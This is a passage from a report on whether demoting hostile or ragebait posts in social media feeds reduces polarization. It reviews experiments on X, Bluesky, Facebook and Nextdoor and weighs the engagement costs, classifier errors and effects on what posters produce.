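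Milli and colleagues also tried a partial remedy for the attacks on the other side that remained in their simulated feed. When a reader had rated several tweets equally, they gave priority to those without hostility towards the other side, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without adding more content from the reader's own side. The method requires a label for every tweet, so a platform would need a classifier to use it.

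## Does demoting inflammatory posts reduce hostility?

Demoting hostile political posts seems to make people slightly warmer towards the other party. The most direct evidence is from Piccardi and colleagues, who tested demotion on its own on X in the summer of 2024. Two larger experiments, one on three platforms and one on Bluesky, ran around that year's US presidential election and combined demotion with other changes. Any changes researchers found in people's feelings were small, but the large Meta trials of 2020 had found none.

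### A week of demotion on X

Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments, published in *Science* in 2025. In one, their browser extension moved AAPA posts (political posts expressing at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes) far down the feed. In the other, it inserted extra AAPA posts near the top, chosen from the most hostile posts X had just recommended to other participants on the same political side. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds went through the same software with the same delay but kept their original order.

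Nobody's feed changed for the first three days, to provide a baseline. The altered feeds then ran for seven days. Of the 1,662 people who qualified and filled in the first survey, 1,256 finished, including 727 in the demotion experiment. Two-thirds were Democrats and the rest were Republicans.

The table compares each altered feed with its control group. Warmth and anger are scored from 0 to 100, and the brackets give 95% intervals, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

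| | AAPA posts demoted | AAPA posts added |
|---|---|---|
| AAPA posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

The main estimate is 2.11 degrees, but the true effect could be almost nothing or as much as four degrees. If it were 2.11, an identical experiment would reach statistical significance only a little more than half the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation once we consider the second experiment, in which adding posts had the opposite effect. If neither demoting nor adding posts had any effect, both experiments would produce results this strong in the predicted directions only about once in 3,000 attempts.

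The two experiments had effects of almost the same size, though they changed exposure by very different amounts. By the study's averages, people saw about 17 AAPA posts a day before the feeds changed, so demotion removed about 15 a day and the other experiment added about four. The added posts may each have had more influence because they were especially hostile. The intervals are also wide enough that one true effect could be several times the other.

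While people scrolled, the extension showed them short surveys in the feed just after an AAPA post. People in the control group had therefore probably just read a hostile post when they said how angry they felt, while people in the demotion group had not. Sadness also fell, by 3.7 points. In the survey after the experiment, participants recalled how often social media had made them feel various emotions that week, and the groups no longer differed significantly. Piccardi and colleagues think the emotional effects were short-lived, but people may also be bad at remembering small irritations from the past week.

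Participants are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because few could tell what had changed. About 74% said the extension hadn't affected their experience. The researchers also trained a model to guess from participants' comments whether their feeds had changed, but it did no better than chance.

A harder problem is that AAPA posts are all political, so demoting them also reduces the amount of politics in the feed. If other posts filled the gaps in their usual proportions, political content would have fallen from about 32% to about 25%. People might have felt warmer because they saw less contempt, or because they spent less time thinking about parties. Demoting the same number of polite political posts for another group could separate these explanations, but the experiment had no such group.

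An exploratory analysis suggests that contempt in political posts may contribute to hostility. People felt colder towards the other party at the end if a larger share of the political posts in their feed expressed partisan animosity, opposed cooperation between the parties, or gave a one-sided account of political facts. The analysis took people's earlier ratings into account, but these are still correlations, and people who already disliked the other party more may have attracted such posts.

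Demotion also didn't measurably change the other attitudes that the AAPA score covers. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, people who saw fewer posts supporting partisan violence or undemocratic candidates still supported such violence and candidates about as much as before.

In the 2024 preprint, people in the demotion group spent 42 minutes a day on X, compared with 47 in the control group, and liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were those in reposts, replies and daily visits. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the *Science* version, reports slightly less time and fewer likes, consistent with the direction of the preprint's figures. Before the feeds changed, people liked AAPA posts slightly less often than other political posts (4.6% compared with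 5.2%).

### Five systems on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and ran longer. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who would keep a browser extension installed for at least a week. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of five ranking systems, which changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September or October 2024 until early 2025. Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the election, and in the days before the January inauguration. By the final survey, the treatment groups had used altered feeds for three to four months.

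For all five systems together, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (95% interval: 0.003 to 0.051). The measure combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the average gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from a typical 40. This change was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, with an interval from 3.0 degrees narrower to 0.1 degrees wider.

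About half of the fall in polarization seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party. If feeling thermometer ratings followed the same pattern, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the increase on X. Liking their own side less does make people less partisan, but whether that counts as progress is debatable.

General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for it. An index of experiences on the platforms got slightly worse. It included whether people had made a meaningful connection in the past two weeks and whether they had seen something they considered bad for the world.

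Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, there would be a 40% chance of at least one result looking significant at the usual 5% level. The polarization result, with a p-value of about 0.02, wouldn't be significant after a strict correction for ten tests. But reducing polarization was the stated purpose of four of the five systems, so the researchers didn't single it out after seeing the results.

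The table shows the results for each system. Negative numbers in the third column mean less polarization, and negative numbers in the fourth mean worse experiences. Both columns are in standard deviations.

| System | Comments reordered too? | Polarization (95% interval) | Experiences | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts, demote hostile ones | Yes | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
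| Promote constructive posts only | Yes | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Replace some politics with posts that challenge stereotypes | No | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Replace politics with posts both parties would value | No | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| Add reliable news | No | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 |

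The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of demotion. Both systems promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, but only the first also penalized insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage. Polarization fell significantly only with the penalties, which is encouraging for demotion, but the difference between the two systems was small enough to be chance. Their intervals overlap heavily, and a true effect of −0.03 for both would fit the data well.

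Both systems reordered comments as well as posts, so even a clear difference between them might have come from the system with penalties hiding insulting comments rather than demoting posts in the feed.

The fourth system's result weakens the case for demotion. The system replaced every post it recognised as political or social with one that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. That should have removed most of the hostile political posts from people's main feeds, yet it had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. There are possible explanations. The classifier missed some political posts, nobody had systematically checked the language model's ratings, and comments stayed as they were. The interval around the estimate also includes an effect as large as that of the first system. But if seeing hostile posts were a powerful cause of hostility, I would have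 expected a larger effect.

Adding news worked as well as penalizing hostility. It added up to 15% more posts, which demoted the others only by pushing them down the feed. It also made people's reported experiences worse, while the system with penalties did not make them significantly worse. News about politics can be unpleasant to read, even when it comes from a reliable source.

The main engagement results are a fall of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and a rise of 0.32 on X. The researchers describe these as averages across all five systems, but they almost exactly match the combined result for the first two. A simple average of the five would be about −0.29 on Facebook and +0.13 on X. The difference is probably because the statistical method compares people who started on the same dates, and the other three systems started later. Either way, the first row of the table is a better guide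 to the effect of demotion. People with the system in that row spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X, and the changes roughly cancelled out.

### Limiting extreme accounts on Bluesky

The third experiment changed which accounts had the most influence. William Brady, whose earlier work compared how outraged people felt with how outraged they seemed, led a team that built its own feeds for Bluesky. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which *Nature* published in 2026. The researchers randomly gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election:

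- an engagement-based feed, modelled on those of X and Meta
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which limited the influence of extreme and very active accounts

Because Bluesky lets anyone publish a feed, the team controlled the whole ranking instead of reordering posts a company had already selected, so it could measure what ranking by engagement added. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight reports a 57% increase for political posts after the election, so the 80% figure may apply to outrage in particular.

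The diversified feed showed people less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, but it's less clear how. Northwestern University says that the feed demoted people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely to appear. In Kellogg Insight, Brady says that the team wasn't making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out the influence of different users. If the first description is right, the feed combined demotion with promotion of constructive content, much like the first system in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. If the second is right, a platform could reduce toxicity just by demoting a few accounts, without classifying each post.

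In either case, the comparison is with a feed the researchers built to maximize engagement. A chronological feed also exposed people to less contentious content, according to Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media*, so part of the benefit came from not ranking by engagement.

People with the engagement-based feed came to overestimate how hostile their network was towards the other party, particularly after the election. They also misjudged how others felt about toxic posts, but the university's two accounts give opposite directions for this error. In one, Brady says that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts". According to the other, in Kellogg Insight, users thought their network was less tolerant of such posts than it was. The second version seems more likely, because both accounts call the result a surprise, and the researchers had expected people who saw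 more toxicity to think it more acceptable. It also fits Brady's explanation that toxic posts often start fights, and someone who sees the fights may conclude that everybody disapproves.

People with the diversified feed judged these norms more accurately. After the election, they also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. The engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study interacted with toxic or outraged posts, which suggests that a small group produced most of the engagement that spread them.

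These results are about exposure and perception. Northwestern reports that people changed their minds about how much others disliked the other party, but it does not report that they came to dislike it less themselves. Seeing other people's hostility more accurately might eventually make someone less hostile, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

### How large and how lasting?

| | X | Facebook, X and Reddit | Bluesky |
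|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,256 | 9,386 | 2,000 |
| Time with an altered feed | 7 days | 3 to 4 months before the last survey | 8 weeks |
| Main change | Hostile political posts demoted | Five systems, one of which demoted hostile posts | Extreme accounts limited |
| Compared with | X's own ranking | The platforms' own rankings | An engagement-based feed built for the study |
| Hostile content seen | 91% fewer AAPA posts | Left to a later paper | Less toxicity and outrage |
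| Feelings about the parties | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer | Gap 1.5 degrees narrower | No change reported |
| Users' experience | Most noticed nothing | Slightly worse overall | More enjoyable after the election |
| Activity | No significant change in the preprint | Less time on Facebook, more on X | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |

The first two studies compare their effects with the long rise in American polarization. By that measure, demotion on X reversed about three years of the rise, and the five systems reversed about two and a half. This comparison makes the effects sound larger than they are, because polarization has risen by only around 0.6 degrees a year. A small average effect can also result from larger changes in a few people. If one person in ten on X had warmed by 21 degrees and the rest hadn't changed, the average would still be 2.1. However, neither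 party, nor any other group that Piccardi and colleagues examined, responded significantly more than the rest.

Other methods have larger effects at first. Stray and colleagues cite a review of attempts to reduce partisan hostility in which the average improvement was 5.4 degrees. Most of these attempts were single sessions whose effects may not last, and a platform couldn't easily put millions of people through them. A ranking change can run for years without requiring users to do anything.

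Nobody has shown that the effects outlast the altered feed. The final surveys on X came the day after the experiment, and participants in the five-system study still had their altered feeds when they answered. The five-system estimate also combines the surveys from before the election and before the inauguration, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew or faded between them. Stray and colleagues suspect the effect they measured was stable, because users usually adjust to a ranking change within about three months, and participants had had their altered feeds for at least that long by the final survey. Separate results for that survey would test this better.

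Because a browser extension works only on a computer, people could still see the original feeds on their phones. In the five-system study, where this matters most, just over half of participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of only about nine minutes a day across the three sites. The extension therefore changed only a small part of what most people saw. In the X study, participants were told to use only the website and spent about 44 minutes a day on it. Less exposure to the altered feeds may explain why the larger five-system study found no bigger effect after months than the X study found after a week.

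The small effect may also have come mainly from X. Among people who hadn't used X on their computers before the five-system study, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Most of the earlier null results came from Facebook and Instagram, so demotion may work better on a platform like X, which has more political conflict. This is a guess, because the difference between X users and the other participants could also be chance.

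In the larger study, only 3,739 of the about 17,000 people who installed the extension completed the final survey. Similar shares of each group dropped out, so the comparison is probably fair for those who stayed. But people who keep the extension installed for months may be more patient than the average user, and perhaps less drawn to online fights.

All three studies also took place in the United States around a bitterly contested election, and the X and Bluesky studies recruited only people who identified with one of the two major parties. An election fills feeds with hostile posts, so there is more to demote. It also exposes people to hostility from television, relatives and campaign leaflets, which feed ranking can't change. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller outside an election period, or in a country with several major parties.

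The results on hostility are based on self-reported feelings. None of the studies measured whether people treated neighbours from the other party better, and the two that asked about support for political violence found no significant change. The five-system study also put questions about anger and the other party directly into people's feeds and found no significant effects, possibly because few people answered.

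### If everyone's feed changed

In each experiment, the participants were a tiny fraction of the platform's users. Their friends and favourite politicians kept seeing and posting the same things as before. A platform that changed everybody's feed at once could get a larger effect. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that less polarized people like and share less polarizing content, so each person's calmer feed would make other people's feeds a little calmer too.

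A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that demotion directly warms each person by d degrees, and that every extra degree of warmth among everyone else adds r degrees through what they post and share. The total effect is then

total effect = d / (1 − r)

With the X study's d of 2.1, an r of 0.3 would give a total of 3.0 degrees. But r could also be negative, for example if people who lose their audience find new ways to provoke. An r of −0.3 would give a total of 1.6 degrees. Both values of r are invented, and an experiment on scattered individuals can't measure the real one. A platform could estimate r better by changing the feeds of whole cities or groups of friends and comparing them with others.

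The direct effect might also shrink if a platform demoted these posts for everyone. Participants in the experiment on X mostly didn't notice the demotion, but a platform-wide change would make the news, and some users would resent it. Before the experiment, AAPA posts made up 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% in Democrats', so demotion would affect slightly more of the political posts Republicans see. Even if the classifier were fair, some Republicans would conclude that the platform was biased against them and blame Democrats.

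A platform would probably also demote less aggressively than the researchers did. If a milder penalty removed half of the AAPA posts instead of 91%, and the effect were proportional, warmth would rise by about 1.2 degrees instead of 2.1. But the platform could also apply the penalty on phones, where most people use social media, and keep it in place for years.

### Hostility and deliberate provocation

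None of the three experiments specifically targeted ragebait. The extension on X demoted posts for the attitudes they expressed, the five-system study penalized qualities such as insults and moral outrage, and the Bluesky feed limited extreme accounts. One of the five systems had a filter for "outrage-bait", but it only screened posts the researchers were adding to people's feeds and did not demote posts already there.

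Some of the demoted posts were surely ragebait, and others were sincere. The improvement in warmth is an average over both kinds of post, and nobody knows how much demoting each kind contributed.

Feelings towards a political party are also the wrong measure for non-political ragebait. The fall in anger while scrolling is more relevant, since a video about tipping could irritate people in the same way, but the researchers measured it only for political posts.

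To test whether a poster's intention changes the effect of demotion, researchers could recruit people who admit to posting provocation for money and match their posts with equally hostile ones from people who mean what they say. They could then demote each set for a different group of readers. If hostility fell equally in both groups, a platform that only wanted to reduce hostility wouldn't need to know why anyone had posted, though it would still have to decide whether demoting sincere posts was fair to the people who wrote them.

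## What does demotion cost the platform and its users?

A stronger penalty on ragebait removes more of it, but it also reduces engagement and hides more posts that are sincere. The evidence conflicts on how much engagement is lost. In one experiment, hiding toxic posts cut the number of ads people saw on Facebook by 27%, while a much larger trial on Nextdoor found no significant loss.

### Why the cost rises with the penalty

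Suppose a platform again multiplies each post's score by 1 − d × p, where d is the strength of the demotion and p is the probability that the post is ragebait. Before demotion, a feed includes five ragebait posts (p = 0.8) scoring 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.29 and 0.50, and three sincere complaints (p = 0.4) scoring 0.16, 0.19 and 0.25. If demotion takes any of these posts below 0.14, a calm post scoring 0.14 replaces it. All the numbers are invented.

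| Strength (d) | Ragebait posts removed | Complaints removed | Predicted engagement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 18% |
| 1.0 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 37% |

On a graph of engagement lost against ragebait removed, these points form a curve that starts almost flat and then climbs steeply. A weak penalty only swaps posts with nearly equal scores, such as 0.15 and 0.14. Removing the last ragebait post loses slightly more engagement than all the earlier swaps together, because that post was the most engaging. The percentages would be much smaller for a whole feed, because the penalty hardly affects most of the posts in it.

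At the 55% precision estimated for the Tokyo classifier, 45 of every 100 demoted posts would be mistakes. Raising the classifier's threshold would usually reduce these mistakes but let more inflammatory posts through. The table shows this trade-off at different thresholds. The middle row uses the Tokyo estimate, and the numbers in the other rows are invented.

| Threshold, for 10,000 posts | Ragebait caught | Ragebait missed | Other posts wrongly flagged | Precision |
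|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 390 | 21 | 790 | 33% |
| Middle | 354 | 57 | 288 | 55% |
| High | 240 | 171 | 60 | 80% |
| Very high | 103 | 308 | 7 | 94% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the high one spares 228 innocent posts and lets 114 ragebait posts through. The next step spares only 53 and lets through another 137. The best place to stop depends on how bad each mistake is. If wrongly demoting a post does harm h, and demoting real ragebait does good b, demotion is worthwhile when

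p > h / (h + b)

If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, someone who thinks demoting a waitress's true complaint is three times as bad as leaving the one-cent video alone should therefore demote only posts with a probability above 0.75 of being deliberately inflammatory.

### Six weeks without toxic posts

The best evidence that platforms lose engagement comes from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025). In summer 2022, the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them for six weeks, without notice. It hid anything its classifier predicted at least three in ten raters would call toxic, which was 6.6% of the content the platforms offered.

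| Change per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9%) | −0.4 minutes (not significant) | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Ads seen | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%, borderline) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | No significant change |

At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand Facebook ads, showing a user 2.3 fewer ads loses the platform about 1.5 cents a day. The extension didn't hide users' own posts, so the fact that those posts became less toxic suggests that people pick up the tone of what they read.

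People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, which offset most of the roughly 2.3 minutes they cut from the three platforms. If only one company demotes inflammatory content, it may therefore lose some users and their advertising revenue to competitors.

The engagement results aren't very secure. A user's activity tends to be similar from day to day, and when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a method that allows for this, the overall fall in engagement was significant only at the 10% level. The Facebook result and the fall in users' own toxicity remained significant at the 5% level. The latest version of the paper, revised in May 2026, reports effects in the same directions on time spent, advertising, users' own posts and the move to other platforms.

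### Facebook ships the weaker version

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook faced this trade-off in 2020. The company asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, then demoted those posts. Users then saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often.

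The team tried again with a weaker penalty on a larger set of posts. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but visits and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version. The result fits the curve above, since a mild penalty on many posts mostly makes swaps that lose little engagement. A Facebook spokesman told the newspaper that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

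Later disclosures suggest that engagement has continued to influence such decisions. In a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished, a Meta engineer says senior management told him to allow more "borderline" harmful content, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories, to compete with TikTok. He recalls being told that this was because "the stock price is down".

Documents from lawsuits against several technology companies also describe a proposed audit of Facebook features such as autoplay and endless scroll. According to Egypt Independent, one document said the audit could improve users' well-being but listed lower engagement among the possible trade-offs. Facebook never carried out the audit. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reports another concern, that outside researchers might recommend changes the product teams would refuse to make. This is only indirect evidence about demotion, because the audit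 wasn't about angry posts.

In August 2026, a Meta executive told a Tennessee jury that Instagram doesn't optimise for time spent because doing so would make its ads less lucrative (MLex, 2026). Meta was defending itself against a claim that it had made Instagram deceptively addictive, so it had good reason to say this. But the argument is plausible, because an advertiser gains little from someone who spends an hour arguing with strangers and never looks at an ad.

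### Why other experiments found little loss

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. In the second, Nextdoor hid from half the participants any post or comment with a Perspective toxicity score of at least 0.70. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but visits, posts viewed and ads viewed did not change significantly over 60 days. Users didn't write fewer offensive posts either.

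The simplest explanation is that Nextdoor had few offensive posts to hide. They made up only about one in 1,700 post views in the control group, whereas the extension hid about one in 15 items on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. If ragebait is anywhere near as common as the 4% that Qi and colleagues found, a platform would probably lose more by demoting it than Nextdoor lost by hiding offensive posts.

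Even a trial this large can miss a commercially important change. The published averages imply that the number of ads viewed fell by about 5% relative to the control group, with a 95% interval from an 11% fall to a 1.5% rise. A real fall of 11% is unlikely when so few posts disappeared, but the data don't exclude it. The estimate for visits is more precise, with an interval from a 2.6% fall to a 1.1% rise. The preprint of the much smaller demotion experiment on X reported about a tenth less time spent, which could also have been chance.

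The effect of demotion also depends on what replaces the demoted posts. In the study that found people spent slightly more time on X, every system promoted or added posts that the researchers considered constructive or informative. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that instead replaced personalised recommendations with random posts, and people spent 35% less time online over a month. Toxic posts made up only 3% of what the control group shared, so the drop probably came mostly from boredom rather than from seeing less abuse.

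### Two weeks or two years

Tests can also produce different results because they run for different lengths of time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the same workshop of platform experts that Milli and colleagues cite, reports that companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. That is long enough to see people spend less time in the app but too short to see whether they eventually stop using it.

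Three weeks after YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5%. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran the reverse test, removing some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for one random group. After a month, these people were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

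A small drop in the share of users who leave can eventually outweigh an immediate loss in time spent on the platform. Suppose demotion reduces each user's time by 1% but also lowers the share of users who leave each month from 2% to 1.9%. After about ten months, total monthly time would match what it would have been without demotion, and it would be higher from then on. A two-week test would show a loss of nearly 1%, and the company would probably drop the change.

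With the long-term comparison groups that *Better Feeds* recommends, a platform could check after two years how many people with and without the ragebait penalty were still using the app, how many ads they saw, and how they answered surveys. Like the browser experiments, this comparison would miss any change in what people post.

### Time and enjoyment

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that people who spend less time on a platform when toxic posts are hidden don't necessarily miss those posts. They give the example of a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments and perhaps replying. Seeing more toxic posts would increase this user's engagement but leave the user worse off.

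In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although doing so took time and earned them nothing. Weaker evidence suggested that people wanted more money to read further posts like a hateful one than to read further posts like a neutral one. Swearing had no such effect, and people found a profane post more entertaining than a similar one without profanity. A platform that measures only clicks would treat the hateful post and the profane one alike. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers, recommends measuring engagement alongside the outcome a change is meant to improve, so that the trade-off is visible.

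Users don't always benefit when hostile posts are hidden. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in a study of 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect.

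Loneliness also increased, and the harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from big creators or organisations. A possible explanation is that a friend's bitter post about work, even if toxic, tells you that your friend is having a bad time. If so, demoting the tipper's video would do less harm than demoting the friend's post, because viewers have no relationship with him to lose. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest moderating posts from peers more lightly than those from influencers, or labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them.

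This surprising result comes from one study. The 2022 hiding experiment found no significant change in well-being, though only about half its participants answered the final survey. The larger five-system study found no effect on mental health. Unlike hidden posts, demoted posts also remain available to people who scroll. Still, the surprising result is a good reason for platforms to measure well-being instead of assuming that a calmer feed improves it.

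### Activists and newsrooms

Some legitimate speakers lose far more views than the average. If the Tokyo classifier wrongly flags about 3% of innocent posts but 32% of the near misses, and demotion removes 70% of a flagged post's views, a typical innocent author loses about 2% of their views, while an activist whose posts are all near misses loses about 22%.

Demotion would also reduce some subjects more than others. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) simulated stricter moderation on 5 million US political tweets. They converted each tweet into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how much the distribution changed when they deleted toxic tweets. Deleting the 3% of tweets with toxicity scores above 0.8 changed the distribution about as much as deleting four of the 67 topics at random, which removed 6% of tweets. Deleting 3% of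 tweets at random barely changed it.

Insults against politicians were the most affected, but discussions of racism and Black Lives Matter also lost many tweets. A better classifier would still remove more tweets about some subjects than others, because people discuss some subjects more angrily. The distortion was smaller when a language model rewrote the toxic tweets politely, which suggests deletion had removed opinions as well as rude words. A platform could hardly rewrite the waitress's complaint without her consent, but it could offer her a calmer draft before she posts. Demotion would distort the discussion in the same direction as deletion, but less.

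News outlets face a further risk if the platform judges a post by the reactions to it, because they can't control who comments. Facebook built a classifier for "hate bait", meaning posts that break no hate-speech rule but provoke many hateful comments. Roose and colleagues report that the company used it only on groups, after its policy team found that applying it to pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, denied that politics was the reason. He said that using it on pages could unfairly punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that people could sabotage a page by spamming it with abuse.

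Vague categories cause similar trouble. When Facebook decided to show less political news, Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news* asked whether that meant only posts naming parties and officials or also posts about climate change and abortion. Facebook didn't say. A newsroom can't tell which stories will lose it readers, so it may avoid politics altogether.

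### Computing and delay

Classifying every post costs far less than the advertising revenue a platform might lose. Suppose a platform has 100 million daily users who write 200 million posts a day. If a language model processes 300 tokens per post, including its instructions, at a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, classification costs $6,000 a day. Losing 1.5 cents of advertising revenue per user, as in the Facebook estimate, would cost $1.5 million a day. Video would be far more expensive to classify, but even at 50 times the price, classification would cost a fifth of the lost revenue.

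A platform also only needs to classify each post once, however many people see it. The extension in the 2022 experiment had to send posts to the researchers' server as they loaded. Eight small machines handled the work, and on Twitter the median delay before a toxic post disappeared was 407 milliseconds. Because the sites load posts before users reach them, people usually didn't see posts disappear.

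Waiting for users to report a post is much slower than scoring it almost immediately after someone writes it, as Nextdoor did in its second trial. In the first trial, the company hid an offensive comment only after someone had reported it, and views of such comments fell by just 12%.

Staff may cost more than computing. If the same platform flagged 6.4% of its posts, it would demote about 13 million a day. If one author in a thousand appealed and each appeal took three minutes, the platform would need about 80 people working full days just to read them.

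## Do posters adapt when the ranking changes?

Estimates of the downsides of demotion mostly assume that people will keep posting the same things. But the tipper films whatever earns him money. If the feed stopped promoting his videos, he might make something kinder, disguise the provocation, or quit and leave his audience to someone else. People who post for a living seem to respond to what platforms reward, but there is much less evidence that ordinary users do.

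### Why tests on readers can miss it

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls engagement-based ranking a "selection environment". Posters learn which messages it spreads, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. Short experiments could therefore find little effect on readers' opinions even if ranking was doing serious damage.

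Suppose the tipper has a million viewers and researchers demote his videos for 1,000 of them. He loses at most 0.1% of his audience and has no reason to change his videos. If the platform demoted them for everybody, he could lose most of his income. Researchers can't learn how he would respond to that from an experiment on scattered viewers.

On the blog *Never Met a Science*, the political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and argues that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. His argument and Clementson's are both plausible, but neither is a measurement. To get one, a platform could randomly choose authors instead of readers, reduce the reach of their provocative posts for several months, and see whether their writing changed.

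### Learning what is normal

Ranking might also influence people who have nothing to sell, by changing their idea of what others post. Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023) proposed that people are especially inclined to learn from moral and emotional messages and from members of their own group. Algorithms that exploit this inclination show people too many such messages, which leads them to misjudge what others think.

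*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tests this idea in four preregistered experiments with 7,295 participants in a simulated social network. Ranking by engagement filled feeds with moralised, emotional political posts that favoured the participant's own side. Participants overestimated how normal such posts were, and this misjudgment statistically accounted for their stronger intention to post similar content. The researchers controlled which feed people saw but not what they believed, so the link from belief to intention is less certain than the effect of the feed.

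A bridging algorithm reduced these posts, but participants then made the opposite error and thought some of them were less normal than they were. That could also do harm, because a waitress who never sees other waiters' complaints may conclude that only her manager steals tips.

People don't always post when they intend to, and the engagement-based feed on Bluesky didn't significantly change how much they posted. Brady told Northwestern University that engagement-based ranking shapes what people see more reliably than what they do, at least over two months. He also suggested to Kellogg Insight that many people keep their opinions to themselves because they fear attack. If he's right, a hostile feed may change what gets posted mainly by silencing moderate people.

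Other experiments on users' behaviour had mixed results. When researchers hid toxic posts in 2022, people's own posts became less toxic on Facebook and Twitter, but not on Nextdoor. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform, random recommendations reduced exposure to toxic posts by 27%. People then shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, because those who liked such posts went looking for them.

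These studies mostly observed ordinary users. Only about 6% of Bluesky posts were toxic, and small groups wrote most of the extreme ones. A sample of 2,000 users probably includes few people who earn a living from their posts, so it could miss a large change in what they post.

### A model of quality and bait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse those producers with a mathematical model. Each creator chooses how much quality (q) and how much bait (b) to put into a post. Quality is effort that benefits readers, such as checking facts. Bait also raises engagement but makes the post worse for readers, as offensive wording does. In the version based on Twitter:

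engagement = q + b

value to the reader = α + q − b/t

cost to the creator = q + γ × b

Here α is what a post is worth to a reader if its creator made no effort, t is the reader's tolerance for bait, and γ is the cost of bait compared with quality. Bait is always cheaper, so γ is less than 1. The game has three steps:

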